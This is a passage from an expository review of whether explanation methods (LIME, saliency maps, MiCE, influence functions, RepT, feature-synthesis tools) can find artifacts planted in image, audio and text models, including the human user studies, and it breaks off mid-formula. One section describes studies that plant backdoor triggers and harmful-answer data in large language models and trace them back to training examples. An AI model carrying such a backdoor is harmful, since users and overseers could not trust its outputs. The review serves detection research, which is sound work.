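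Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, also object to the scoring. They argue that comparing regions is too insensitive and that the 2021 design doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. Their test restores only the individual pixels that a method ranked highest, instead of using a box. They then check both that the model's confidence in the planted class falls and that its confidence in the true class recovers, since a method could cause the fall merely by disrupting the model.

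They also note that a method's results can depend on whether the signs of its scores are ignored and which of the model's outputs it explains. Similar choices mattered a lot for text. However, they left out LIME and occlusion, which they consider unreliable and computationally demanding, so their test can't show which of the two earlier winners was better.

### Coughs in happy voices

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted coughs in IEMOCAP, a collection of recorded speech. They trained a model to label each clip happy, angry, sad or neutral, and added one of 40 recorded coughs at a random moment to every happy clip and no others.

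The model's ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranked happy clips above the rest, was 0.761 after training on the original recordings and 0.943 after training with coughs added. The coughs evidently helped the model a great deal, but the increase doesn't show that it used the cough in every clip.

The explainer treats the model as a black box. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the clip into segments of a tenth of a second.
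2. Make about 3,000 copies, each with 20% to 40% of the segments silenced, in runs of one, three or five.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score for the class it originally chose.
4. Train a random forest to predict that score from the list of silenced segments, and rate each segment by how much it helps the forest to predict.

This is LIME's basic approach with a random forest in place of the linear model. Bolaños and colleagues had first compared several versions on five tasks without planted artifacts, such as detecting the word "little" or counting kicks in a drum track, where they knew when each sound occurred. The random forest did best on all five. They infer that linear models can't capture how segments interact. Replacing segments with silence worked better than replacing them with noise on some tasks but worse on the drums, so the choice of filler matters for sound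 as well. On the drums, SHAP ranked first in a deletion test but last when scored against the known positions of the kicks.

For the coughs, the explainer's average AUC was 0.92. Here AUC compares segments instead of clips, so a randomly chosen segment with a cough outranks one without a cough 92% of the time. Even with this high score, the top-ranked segment may not be part of the cough. A five-second clip has 50 segments. If the cough fills five of them, each of those five has, on average, three or four of the other 45 ranked above it. Precision at k, the measure used for text, could therefore be much lower than the AUC.

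Bolaños and colleagues also show explanations of both models' predictions on one clip. For the model trained with coughs, the cough is the most important moment. For the control model, trained on the original recordings, importance peaks at the word "great", with smaller peaks at "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". These words plausibly indicate a happy speaker, and the contrast suggests that the explainer responds to the model and not just to the loudest sound.

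But the control model's explanation also assigns some importance to the cough. Bolaños and colleagues find this reasonable, because a cough may disrupt the prediction of a model that has rarely encountered one. If so, the explanation is correct. Comparing the control model's score for the clip with and without the cough would show whether the cough affects it. They don't report an average AUC for the control model, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.92 an explainer could reach on a model that had never learned to rely on coughs.

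### Testing with only one kind of artifact

A tester who had tried only a single token on an LSTM would have had no reason to avoid gradient times input. Testing only corner patches might have led someone to choose occlusion and then miss most patches that moved. The audio study used only one kind of artifact, a short burst of sound that silencing a few segments removes completely. A faint hum throughout every happy clip would be a much harder test for the same explainer, because silencing a few segments would leave most of the hum. Similarly, heat maps were far less effective at revealing blurred backgrounds than a hospital tag.

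*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) uses simulated images to vary the complexity of the model's reasoning, for example by having a model identify a letter from two boxes elsewhere in the picture. When the reasoning was simple, the leading methods did reasonably well on average, though they still failed in some cases. People debugging a model don't know beforehand how complicated its reasoning is, so a good score on one easy artifact is weak evidence that a method will work on that model.

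LIME came closest to performing well across all the tests. It found nearly all the single tokens and about three quarters of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts, and it had the best recovery rates on photographs. But it needed the right filler for the parts of the input it removed and enough altered copies of each input. Its boxes were also often too large, and on sound, a random forest worked better than its linear model.

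Bastings and colleagues conclude that a developer should decide what kind of shortcut the model might have learned, plant one like it in the same data, train the same type of model, and use whichever method and settings find the planted shortcut. They don't offer a general ranking of methods, and the image and audio results also support choosing a method this way. The procedure requires an extra round of training and prepares the developer only for the kinds of shortcut that somebody thought to plant.

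## Can a tool reveal an artifact that is absent from the input it explains?

A feature-attribution method can score only what is in its input. If a phone review doesn't contain "cousin" or "screen", neither LIME nor gradient saliency can rank those words, so recall is zero whatever the model has learned. In the tests on planted words, patches and coughs, the explained inputs all contained the artifact, but a developer who doesn't know the artifact can't choose inputs that way. If a two-word stain occurs in one review out of 400, the developer must read an average of 400 random reviews to find one that contains it.

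A tool could add every word in the vocabulary to the review, one at a time, and record how the prediction changes. That might expose a one-word stain, but it won't work for phrases, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^24 different six-word sequences. For phrases, the tool needs a source of likely candidates, such as a language model that rewrites the input in plausible ways, or the training data, where the artifact appears word for word.

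### Editing the input until the answer changes

The editing approach explains why a model gave one answer and not another. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) does this by changing a small part of the input so that the model gives the other answer. (Alexis Ross is not the Ross who made Decoy MNIST.) The method, MiCE, uses a predictor, which is the model to be explained, and an editor, T5, which is a language model that can fill gaps in a text.

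They first train the editor to write text that fits a given label:

1. Take a text from the predictor's training data and compute how sensitive the predictor's output for the label is to each word.
2. Blank out the most sensitive words, between 20% and 55% of the text.
3. Put the label in front of the text and train the editor to restore the missing words.

They can then explain a prediction:

1. Choose the answer that the predictor considers second most likely as the target.
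2. Blank out the most sensitive words of the input and put the target answer in front.
3. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and run the predictor on each version.
4. Repeat this for four different amounts of blanking, using a binary search to keep the edit small.
5. If no version changes the answer to the target, edit the three most promising versions again, for up to three rounds in total.

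The first round produces 4 × 15 = 60 versions. Each later round starts from three texts and produces 180 versions, so one explanation can take 420 runs of the predictor.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on 250 examples from each of three datasets. It changed the prediction for every film review by editing about 16% of the words. It was less successful on RACE, a collection of passages with multiple-choice questions, where it changed about 91% of the answers and edited nearly a third of the words. Training the editor mainly kept the edits small. An untrained T5 still changed 99.6% of the predictions on film reviews but edited 34% of the words.

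One of the edits exposed a shortcut that nobody had planted. A very favourable film review ended with the rating "7/10". When MiCE changed the rating to "4/10", the prediction became negative, although the rest of the review still praised the film. To see whether this was a pattern, Ross and colleagues took 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review and looked for words that MiCE had inserted or removed more often than expected from their normal frequency. Numerical ratings were prominent among both the inserted and the removed words, so the predictor had apparently learned to rely on them.

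### A planted phrase in reading tests

Ross and colleagues also tested MiCE with what they call data staining, citing Sippy and colleagues. Their stain was the phrase "It is interesting to note that", placed before the sentence containing the correct answer to a RACE question.

To plant the phrase, they looked for training questions whose correct answer shared at least four consecutive words with a sentence in the passage. They dropped the question if that sentence matched a wrong answer more closely. This left 11,188 of the 87,866 training questions. They then added the phrase to a random sample of about 8,800 of these, or 10% of the training data. They hoped the model would learn to choose the answer closest to the phrase.

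The model may have had little need to use the phrase. In every stained passage, the marked sentence already shared four or more words with the correct answer, so a model could answer correctly by matching words alone.

The stained model and a clean model both scored 84% on the test set, so a developer could not have told which was faulty, which is why Ross and colleagues turned to MiCE. But the scores don't show that the stained model had learned the stain, because the stain was only in the training data. An easy way to check whether the model relies on the stain would be to put the phrase in front of a sentence that supports a wrong answer and count how often each model switches to that answer. Ross and colleagues report no such check, so MiCE's edits are their main evidence that the bug exists as well as their evidence that MiCE can find it.

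### From "All" to "Three"

The example is a passage about a strict father, with a question about how many of his children went to Peking University. The choices are "One", "Two", "Three" and "All". The passage states that all of them did, and the stained model correctly answers "All".

MiCE had to change the model's answer to "Three". It kept the statement about all the children and added "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks" after it. The model then answered "Three". Ross and colleagues argue that the phrase and the word "three" outweighed the explicit statement that all the children went.

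That may be right, but the inserted text also says "three of them" right next to the name of the university, which might be enough to cause the same mistake in a clean model. MiCE looks for small edits but, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee that every part of an edit is necessary. The example also differs from the stained training questions, because a one-word answer like "Three" can't share four consecutive words with a sentence. If the phrase did change the answer, the model had learned to use it more broadly than the planted pattern required.

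Two quick tests would help. The first deletes only the six planted words from the edited passage and checks whether the stained model goes back to "All". The second runs the clean model on the edited passage.

Over the whole experiment, 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the words "interesting to note that", and Ross and colleagues conclude that the edits uncovered the bug. An edit that contains the phrase gives a developer more evidence of the bug than a heat map of the original passage could, but the developer still has to work out that the phrase favours whichever answer comes after it.

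### Did the phrase come from the predictor or the editor?

The 17.2% is hard to interpret without knowing what data the editor was trained on. In the main experiments, Ross and colleagues trained the editor on the predictor's own training data, but their appendix on staining doesn't specify which editor they used with the stained model. *Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, the page for the code published by Ross, Marasović and Peters, gives instructions that use a ready-made editor by default but don't mention the stained model.

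If the editor was trained on the stained data, one in ten of its training passages contained "It is interesting to note that", always in front of a sentence that matched the correct answer. For RACE, the editor's input also includes the question, all the choices and the correct choice, so it could learn that the phrase sometimes comes just before the sentence that matches the given answer. When MiCE then used the editor to write a passage supporting "Three", the editor might include the phrase for that reason alone. The rest of the new sentence could change the prediction, and the phrase would appear in the edit even if it had no effect on the predictor.

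The result is much better evidence of reliance if the editor learned only from clean data. Such an editor would rarely write this exact phrase, but the predictor selects from many versions. If one version in 300 contained the phrase, the 60 versions in the first round would include it at least once about 18% of the time, and a predictor that reacts strongly to the phrase would favour those versions. A rate of 17.2% is therefore possible with a clean editor, though one in 300 seems high for six particular words. I suspect the editor was trained on stained text.

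Running the same editor on the clean model, with the same questions and search settings, would settle this. If 16% of the clean model's edits also contained the phrase, the editor's habits would explain nearly all of the original result. If only 2% did, most of the result would have to come from the stained predictor. With 250 edits for each model, a clean-model rate below about 11% would be statistically distinguishable from the stained model's rate. Any explainer needs a clean-model control, but this one also requires keeping the editor the same.

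The analysis of film ratings has a similar weakness. Ross and colleagues compared the edits with the normal frequency of each word, but an editor trained on film reviews may tend to produce "4/10" in any negative review. The changed predictions make reliance on ratings plausible, and a separate experiment described below supports it.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Ross and colleagues point out that gradient saliency could not have found the phrase in the passage about the strict father, because the passage did not contain it. But thousands of training passages did, and a tool that led the developer to some of them could reveal the phrase without having to generate it.

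Influence functions, which Adebayo and colleagues tried on images, are the best-known method of this kind. They start from a simple question: how would the prediction change if the developer removed one training example and trained the model again? Answering it directly for RACE would take 87,866 rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

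I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is a training example and z′ is the prediction to explain. L is the loss, which measures the model's error on an example, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix describing how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. A positive score means that removing z should increase the loss on z′, so z supported the prediction.

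A model with only two internal numbers shows what H does. Suppose the prediction has the gradient (2, 1), training example A has (1, 0) and training example B has (0, 1.5). Multiplying each example's entries by the prediction's matching entries and adding the products gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1.5. Now suppose the loss curves steeply along the first number and gently along the second, so that H⁻¹ multiplies the first entry by 0.25 and the second by 2. A's score becomes 0.5 and B's becomes 3. B scores higher because the rest of the data constrains the second number only weakly, so removing B would move that number further than removing A would move the first.

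The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is usually untrue for neural networks. For a language model, H is also far too large to invert, so every practical version approximates it or leaves it out. Even an exact calculation could mislead, because training the same model twice can give noticeably different results.

If the developer removes one of the 8,800 stained passages, the others still teach the model the same rule, so the true effect of the removal is close to zero. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that removing examples one at a time can miss the effects of groups. The stained passages may still rank high because they all change the model in similar ways, but their scores won't measure their combined effect.

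### Highlighting words in the training examples

Influence functions return whole training examples, and a developer who reads ten long film reviews may not notice what they have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, therefore combined them with feature attribution. Their method, training-feature attribution, works like this:

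1. Choose a prediction, preferably a mistake.
2. Rank the training examples by their influence on it.
3. In each of the most and least influential examples, score the words. One way is to compute how much the example's influence would change if the word's vector changed slightly.
4. Take the top word from each example and count which words come up most often. For patterns that involve more than single words, look at the highlighted examples instead.
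5. Change the suspected artifact in some new inputs and see whether the predictions change.

A simpler version of steps 3 and 4 trains a small classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential by their words, then lists the words with the largest weights. Step 2 can also rank examples by similarity instead of influence, where similarity is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts.

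This method can reveal a word that is absent from the input. A prediction for a review with the rating "6/10" might lead to a training review that says "8/10", which would suggest that the model uses ratings in general. But the method can only trace connections that affected the prediction. If a stained phone model classifies a review without "cousin" or "screen" by its sentiment, the stained training reviews wouldn't be expected to rank high. MiCE doesn't have this limitation, because it can start from a prediction that the stain didn't affect and search for a change to the input that triggers the stain.

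### Tests on artifacts that nobody planted

Pezeshkpour and colleagues first looked for two known artifacts in models based on BERT. One was the ratings in film reviews. They trained a model on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 others that all contained a rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with the most extreme opposite rating, such as a 1 in a positive review, changed 38%. The model therefore relied on ratings at least some of the time. This independently supports the pattern found with MiCE, though in a different model.

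The other artifact was word overlap. In natural language inference, a model may predict that one sentence follows from another just because they share most of their words. The test pairs came from HANS, a dataset in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Highlighting words in such a pair can't reveal the problem, since all of them overlap. Training pairs are more useful because some of their words overlap and others don't.

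The table shows how often each method put a rating among its top five words, and how often its top word in a training pair appeared in both sentences.

| Method | Film ratings | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient saliency on the test input | 64% | n/a |
| Integrated Gradients on the test input | 78% | n/a |
| Influence alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| Similarity with gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
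| Similarity with Integrated Gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity with a word classifier | 99% | n/a |
| Influence with gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Influence with Integrated Gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Influence with a word classifier | 48% | n/a |

The best combinations did much better than highlighting the test review, but two of the six did worse. A developer using this method would first have to find out which combination works, and this differed between the two artifacts. For word overlap, similarity also did far better than influence functions, although only influence functions are meant to estimate what would happen without a training example.

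The 99% also warrants some caution. Even an extreme reversal left 62% of the predictions unchanged, so the rating may have mattered very little in some reviews. But all 100 reviews contained a rating, so a tool that named it every time would still get a perfect score.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then looked for artifacts they didn't already know about. In a model that detected offensive tweets, the suspicious words included "white", "you" and "!". Replacing "white" with a mask token changed 33.3% of predictions for tweets containing it, compared with 1.8% for a random word. In a model that answered yes-or-no questions, influential training examples often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing the question to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the model's answers changed.

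### Nine students look for planted words

They also planted artifacts in film reviews and asked people to find them. There were three kinds:

- Adjectives: one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", in front of a randomly chosen noun phrase in each positive review.
- First names: one of six common names, such as "Emma" or "Jacob", in place of the names in positive reviews.
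- Pronouns: male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, with "they", "them" or "their" in place of the rest.

In the test set, both positive and negative reviews contained the artifacts, so a model that relied on the artifacts would make mistakes. Nine graduate students experienced with similar models each did three tasks, using a different method and looking for a different kind of artifact each time. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified. They could also write their own texts and see how the model labelled them.

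| Shown to the students | Artifacts identified | Texts tried on the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Test reviews with important words highlighted | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Whole training reviews were almost useless, and most students gave up early when they had only those. The difference between the other two methods is less certain. Each student used each method only once, and the random pairing could have given one method easier artifacts. Students with highlighted training reviews also tried more texts on the model, which is a good way to find an artifact even without an explanation. A comparison group that could query the model but saw no explanations would have shown how much the highlights helped.

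The artifacts were also present in the test reviews. The study therefore shows that highlighted training examples may help people even when the input contains the artifact, but it does not test whether people can find an artifact that the input lacks. The word-overlap experiment comes closer to testing this, since its test pairs contained the artifact in a form that highlighting couldn't reveal.

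### Tracing planted data in larger models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, ran a larger test on three language models with seven or eight billion parameters each. They mixed a small set of planted examples into ordinary training data and checked that the models had learned from them. In one task, the examples taught the model a backdoor, an unwanted response to a secret trigger. The backdoor worked on more than 99% of test prompts in the stained models and on none in the clean models. In another task, the examples taught the model to give harmful answers.

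Li and colleagues then measured what share of each method's ten top-ranked training examples came from the planted set. Influence functions scored between 0.007 and 0.053 for the backdoor and between 0.001 and 0.035 for harmful answers. LESS, a related method that needs less computation, scored 0.90 to 0.98 on harmful answers but at most 0.24 on the backdoor. Their own method, RepT, scored at least 0.99 on both tasks in all three models.

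RepT compares a training example with a test prompt using the model's internal representation at the last word of the prompt and the change to that representation that would make the first word of the response more likely. Examples similar in both respects get a high score. This takes much less computation than working with gradients for billions of parameters, and Li and colleagues argue that it is also less noisy.

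RepT's near-perfect scores don't show that it found the examples that caused the behaviour. The planted examples and the prompts that set off the backdoor all contain the trigger, so any good similarity measure might match them. A keyword search might have matched them too, but Li and colleagues didn't include one among the six methods they compared with RepT. Running RepT on a clean model would show whether its ranking depends on the model's training at all.

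RepT can also score the words within a training example, much like training-feature attribution, but Li and colleagues define these scores only for the words of the response. The scores are suited to finding a false fact in an answer, but a trigger in the prompt would get no score. The developer would have to spot the trigger by comparing the prompts of the top-ranked examples.

Sindlinger and colleagues include a keyword search, BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They cite earlier research in which BM25 was better than a recent influence method at finding the training texts that state a given fact. In their own study, they removed natural features from the training data instead of planting artificial ones. They trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that had a particular feature, such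 as the grammar of "There are few cars". They counted the feature as learned from those sentences only if the model trained with them preferred the correct sentence to a wrong one, "There are all cars", and the model trained without them did not.

They also scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the wrong one. The two sentences differ only in the feature, so the subtraction should cancel the effect of everything else, such as their shared topic, cars. Like MiCE, this method is meant to explain one result by contrasting it with an alternative, but it uses the training data to find the explanation.

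The top-ranked training sentences were relevant on average, but some did not contain the artifact. A developer who highlighted words in those sentences could therefore get a list of related words that omits the artifact.

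## Do people find the planted bug with the tool's help?

A tool's output can contain the artifact and still mislead the person reading it. If a heat map of an X-ray is bright over both a timestamp and a rib, one developer may conclude that the model reads timestamps, and another that it has found a fracture. The results of tests with people therefore depend on both whether the output contains the evidence and whether people draw the right conclusion from it. When people do badly, the tester has to check the output itself to tell which of these went wrong.

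### Captions that may not match the photograph

Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written at the bottom. For each network, they replaced a different share of the correct captions with random words, such as "rabbit". This noise ranged from 0%, where every photograph of a cab had the caption "cab", to 100%, where the captions were useless.

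The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to check what it relied on. If its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it had used the photograph. By this measure, all four networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption for cabs. For cucumbers, which of the two a network relied on more depended on the noise.

They call this an approximate ground truth, and the approximation is weakest for the network trained with perfect captions. A network that relies only on captions must still assign some label to a photograph without one. If that label happens to be "cab", the network will classify every cab correctly without using the content of the photographs. The network trained with 100% noise doesn't have this problem, because it could only have learned from the photographs.

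They then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person judged one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. The six tasks covered the three classes and two kinds of heat map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, people looked at four photographs with their heat maps and rated, from 1 to 10, how important the photograph and the caption each were to the network. They also rated their confidence.

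People using the maps picked the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 300 answers, the margin of error is about six points, so the result is consistent with guessing and rules out more than a slight benefit. People were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For cabs, those who saw maps from the 0% network thought the caption mattered more, and those who saw maps from the 100% network perceived no clear difference.

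This is good evidence that the maps failed to inform people, but it doesn't show whether the maps lacked the information or people misread them. The experiment has no score for the maps themselves, such as the share of attribution that fell on the caption. If a map gave the caption and the photograph equal weight, even a careful reader couldn't have told from it which one the network relied on more. The comparison with TCAV, the concept-based method that the paper introduced, is also uneven. TCAV's scores closely followed the networks' accuracy without captions, but nobody tested whether people could interpret those scores.

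### Birds in the sky and dogs in the bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested both the maps and how well people use them. To test the maps, they trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, using images in which every bird was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, though the later test by Zhou and colleagues suggests that such a network may use the animals too.

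They used SSIM, a measure of image similarity, to compare maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct answer. The first version spreads all the importance evenly over the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on this, but SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.06 and VarGrad 0.08. The second version is each method's own map of the empty background, with the place where the animal would be blanked out. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this, and VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared scored highest.

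Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can diagnose this bug. I find the high scores less convincing, because the second comparison is too easy. An edge detector, which ignores the model, would also score well, because it would mark the same bamboo stems with or without a dog in front of them. The scores also come only from the network trained on fixed backgrounds, so we can't tell how much of the background the methods would highlight for a clean model.

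They tested three other kinds of bug, and the maps were less help with those:

- Wrong labels: they flipped 10% of the training labels. Maps for a mislabelled image closely resembled maps from a network trained with the correct label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99).
- Erased weights: they replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Guided Backprop and several related methods produced much the same maps after the higher layers had been erased.
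- Unfamiliar inputs: they explained pictures of clothing with networks trained on something else. The maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing, although the two ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

The last result shows that judging maps by eye can be misleading, since two maps can look alike to a person but differ in which pixels they rank as most important.

### Would you sell this model?

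For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues switched to a larger network that recognised ten breeds of dog. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Each screen showed them photographs of four breeds, the network's predictions and one kind of heat map. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

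The faulty networks were one trained on randomised labels, one with its top layer erased, one faced with breeds it had never been taught, and one trained with a fixed background for each breed, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees. The control was a normal network. These are the ratings for the normal network and the one trained on fixed backgrounds:

| Heat map | Normal, median | Normal, mean | Fixed backgrounds, median | Fixed backgrounds, mean |
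|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

The paper's main conclusion is that people relied on the predictions, not the maps. This holds for the other three faults, where participants mostly rejected the network because it named the wrong breeds. Anyone who can recognise a breed can spot that mistake without a map. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might use the maps more in a task they know less about.

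The fixed backgrounds are more interesting because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the predictions would usually have been right. Most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, so they had apparently seen the evidence of the bug. With gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, the median rating was two points lower than for the normal network. Adebayo and colleagues describe these participants as uncertain, although their 2022 study treats a median of 2 as a rejection.

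With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty network slightly higher on average than the normal one. This difference may be noise, because the published statistical tests compare the three kinds of map within each network but don't compare the two networks. Still, the method gave people no useful warning. It had also scored among the best on the bird and dog images (0.70 against the evenly spread answer), so a good score for the maps did not lead to good decisions, at least across these two networks.

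The study had no group that saw the predictions without maps. Some participants may have become suspicious from the photographs alone, since a dog pasted in front of a waterfall looks odd. The main question also didn't require anyone to name the fault, so a tester could reject a model because its maps looked strange without finding out that it uses the sky to recognise Chihuahuas.

### What makes a planted bug suitable for a user study?

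*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) sets out conditions that a planted artifact (a "decoy" in the paper) should meet before a tester shows anything to users. The model must be able to learn the decoy, and the tester must verify that it did. The decoy should also look natural, because otherwise people will find it by reading the data and the tester will wrongly credit the explainer.

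An earlier group had inserted the words "text" and "video" at random places in film-review sentences to indicate the label. This produced sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level", and anyone who reads a few of those will notice the stray word. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from the same collection. The remaining sentences were unaltered, but "movie" now appeared only in those labeled positive.

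Two numbers describe a decoy. Productivity is the share of examples containing the decoy that have the most common label among them. Coverage is the share of the whole dataset that contains the decoy. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sentences contain "movie", and half of those are positive and half negative. Productivity is 0.5, so the word is useless as a clue. Deleting the 20 negative ones raises productivity to 1 and leaves a coverage of 20 in 980, or about 2%. A decoy needs high productivity for the model to rely on it instead of learning the real task, and enough coverage for the model to learn it.

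The trained model's accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" was 47.5%, which Idahl and colleagues describe as random chance. A model that relied completely on the word and called all of these sentences positive could also score near one half, because it would be right about exactly the ones that really were positive.

Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word. At that rate, a user would need to read about 90 randomly chosen sentences to have a 95% chance of seeing an affected one. Most studies avoid this problem by showing people only affected examples, which requires knowing the bug in advance. Idahl and colleagues argue that such studies may reveal little about how useful explanations are in practice.

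People did poorly in several of these tests even though the selection of examples favoured them. Every photograph in the caption experiment had a caption, every dog in the fixed-background condition appeared against its telltale background, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues showed their nine students only reviews that the model had got wrong.

### Twelve trojans in one image classifier

Casper and colleagues avoided the selection problem by testing tools that need no affected examples. They planted 12 trojans in one ResNet-50 network by retraining it on altered ImageNet photographs. Four were patches: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Four were styles that made the whole photograph look like jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. The last four were natural features (a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut), which they planted only by relabelling photographs.

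The researchers altered one in 3,000 training images for each patch or style, and about one in 1,500 for each natural feature. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 points. Half of the patches and styles worked on any photograph, and the rest worked on only one class. For example, the strawberry made the network label a red wolf as a goose, but was supposed to have no effect on other animals. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added the strawberry to photographs of other things without changing their labels.

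A feature-synthesis tool constructs an image that sets off a given response in the network. The adversarial patch method is the easiest to follow:

1. Choose the class to investigate, such as "cicada", and start with a patch of random colours.
2. Paste the patch at random places in various photographs.
3. Run the network on them and measure its confidence that each one shows a cicada.
4. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect that confidence, and adjust the pixels to raise it.
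5. Repeat many times, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels so that the patch doesn't turn into static.

If the network has learned to associate forks with the label "cicada", the finished patch may look like a fork. It may also look like a cicada's wing, which is a valid cue for that label, or like nothing a person can recognise.

The other tools differ mainly in how they keep the result recognisable. TABOR adds penalties that favour small, compact triggers. Feature visualisation creates a whole image that strongly activates one unit of the network, either the output for the chosen class or an internal unit linked to it. It can build the image from wave patterns (the Fourier version) or with a small image-generating network (the CPPN version). Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator already trained to produce realistic pictures, and change its internal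 values instead of the pixels. Casper and colleagues added a version that retrains the generator itself so it can produce many different patches.

Their other new tool, SNAFUE, returns real images. It first makes synthetic patches, then searches 265,457 natural image patches for ones the network represents similarly, and keeps those that fool the network best. When the researchers added the four planted patches to this collection, SNAFUE's top ten included the right patch in only two of the four cases.

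### What 1,000 people recognised

The researchers recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at ten synthesised images per tool and chose which of eight options the images resembled. Random guesses would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table averages the published results for each type of trojan.

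| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, internal units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, class output, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, internal units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation, class output, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
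| Feature-level adversaries, original | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Success varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With the original feature-level adversaries, 98% of people identified the fork. With the retrained generator, all 100 people identified the sandwich but only 1% identified the fork, so a developer who chose that tool because it worked for the sandwich could easily have missed the fork.

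People did best on the natural features, even though these were the least reliable triggers and worked on fewer than half of the test images. Hardly anyone found the styles, which worked on at least 82% of images. Most of these tools produce a local patch, which can show a fork but is poorly suited to showing a texture that covers the whole photograph. The questionnaire may also explain part of the difference, because its options were words for natural features and pictures for patches and styles.

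People sometimes did worse with the output of all nine tools than with the output of one. When they saw only the CPPN images of the class output, 97% chose the smiley emoji, but only 70% did when they also saw the output of the eight other tools. For the green star, the figures were 73% and 55%. Both groups saw the CPPN images, so the extra images must have drawn people away from them. Over all 12 trojans, the nine tools together beat the best single tool by two points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

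In 2023, Casper and colleagues also gave the test to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the tool, close to the 0.125 expected from guessing. They concluded that human trials were still the better standard, but CLIP is a weak stand-in for the language models that researchers now use as investigators.

Casper and colleagues tested attribution maps without human participants. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, though five other methods, including LIME and gradient saliency, beat it modestly on average. The paper concludes that synthesis tools "do more with less", since they did not have photographs containing the trigger and the attribution methods did. That is plausible, but the paper scored attribution maps by their correlation with a patch, and synthesis tools by how often people chose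 correctly from eight options. Nobody showed people the attribution maps with the same eight options.

### How a list of answers makes the task easier

The options for the fork question were car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler. Someone who sees only a few thin metallic lines in a synthesised image can rule out most of these and correctly choose "fork". Without the list, the same person might say "comb", "rake" or "railings", or give up.

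One common correction assumes that people either recognise the trigger or guess at random. If a share k recognise it, the expected score on eight options is:

score = k + (1 − k)/8

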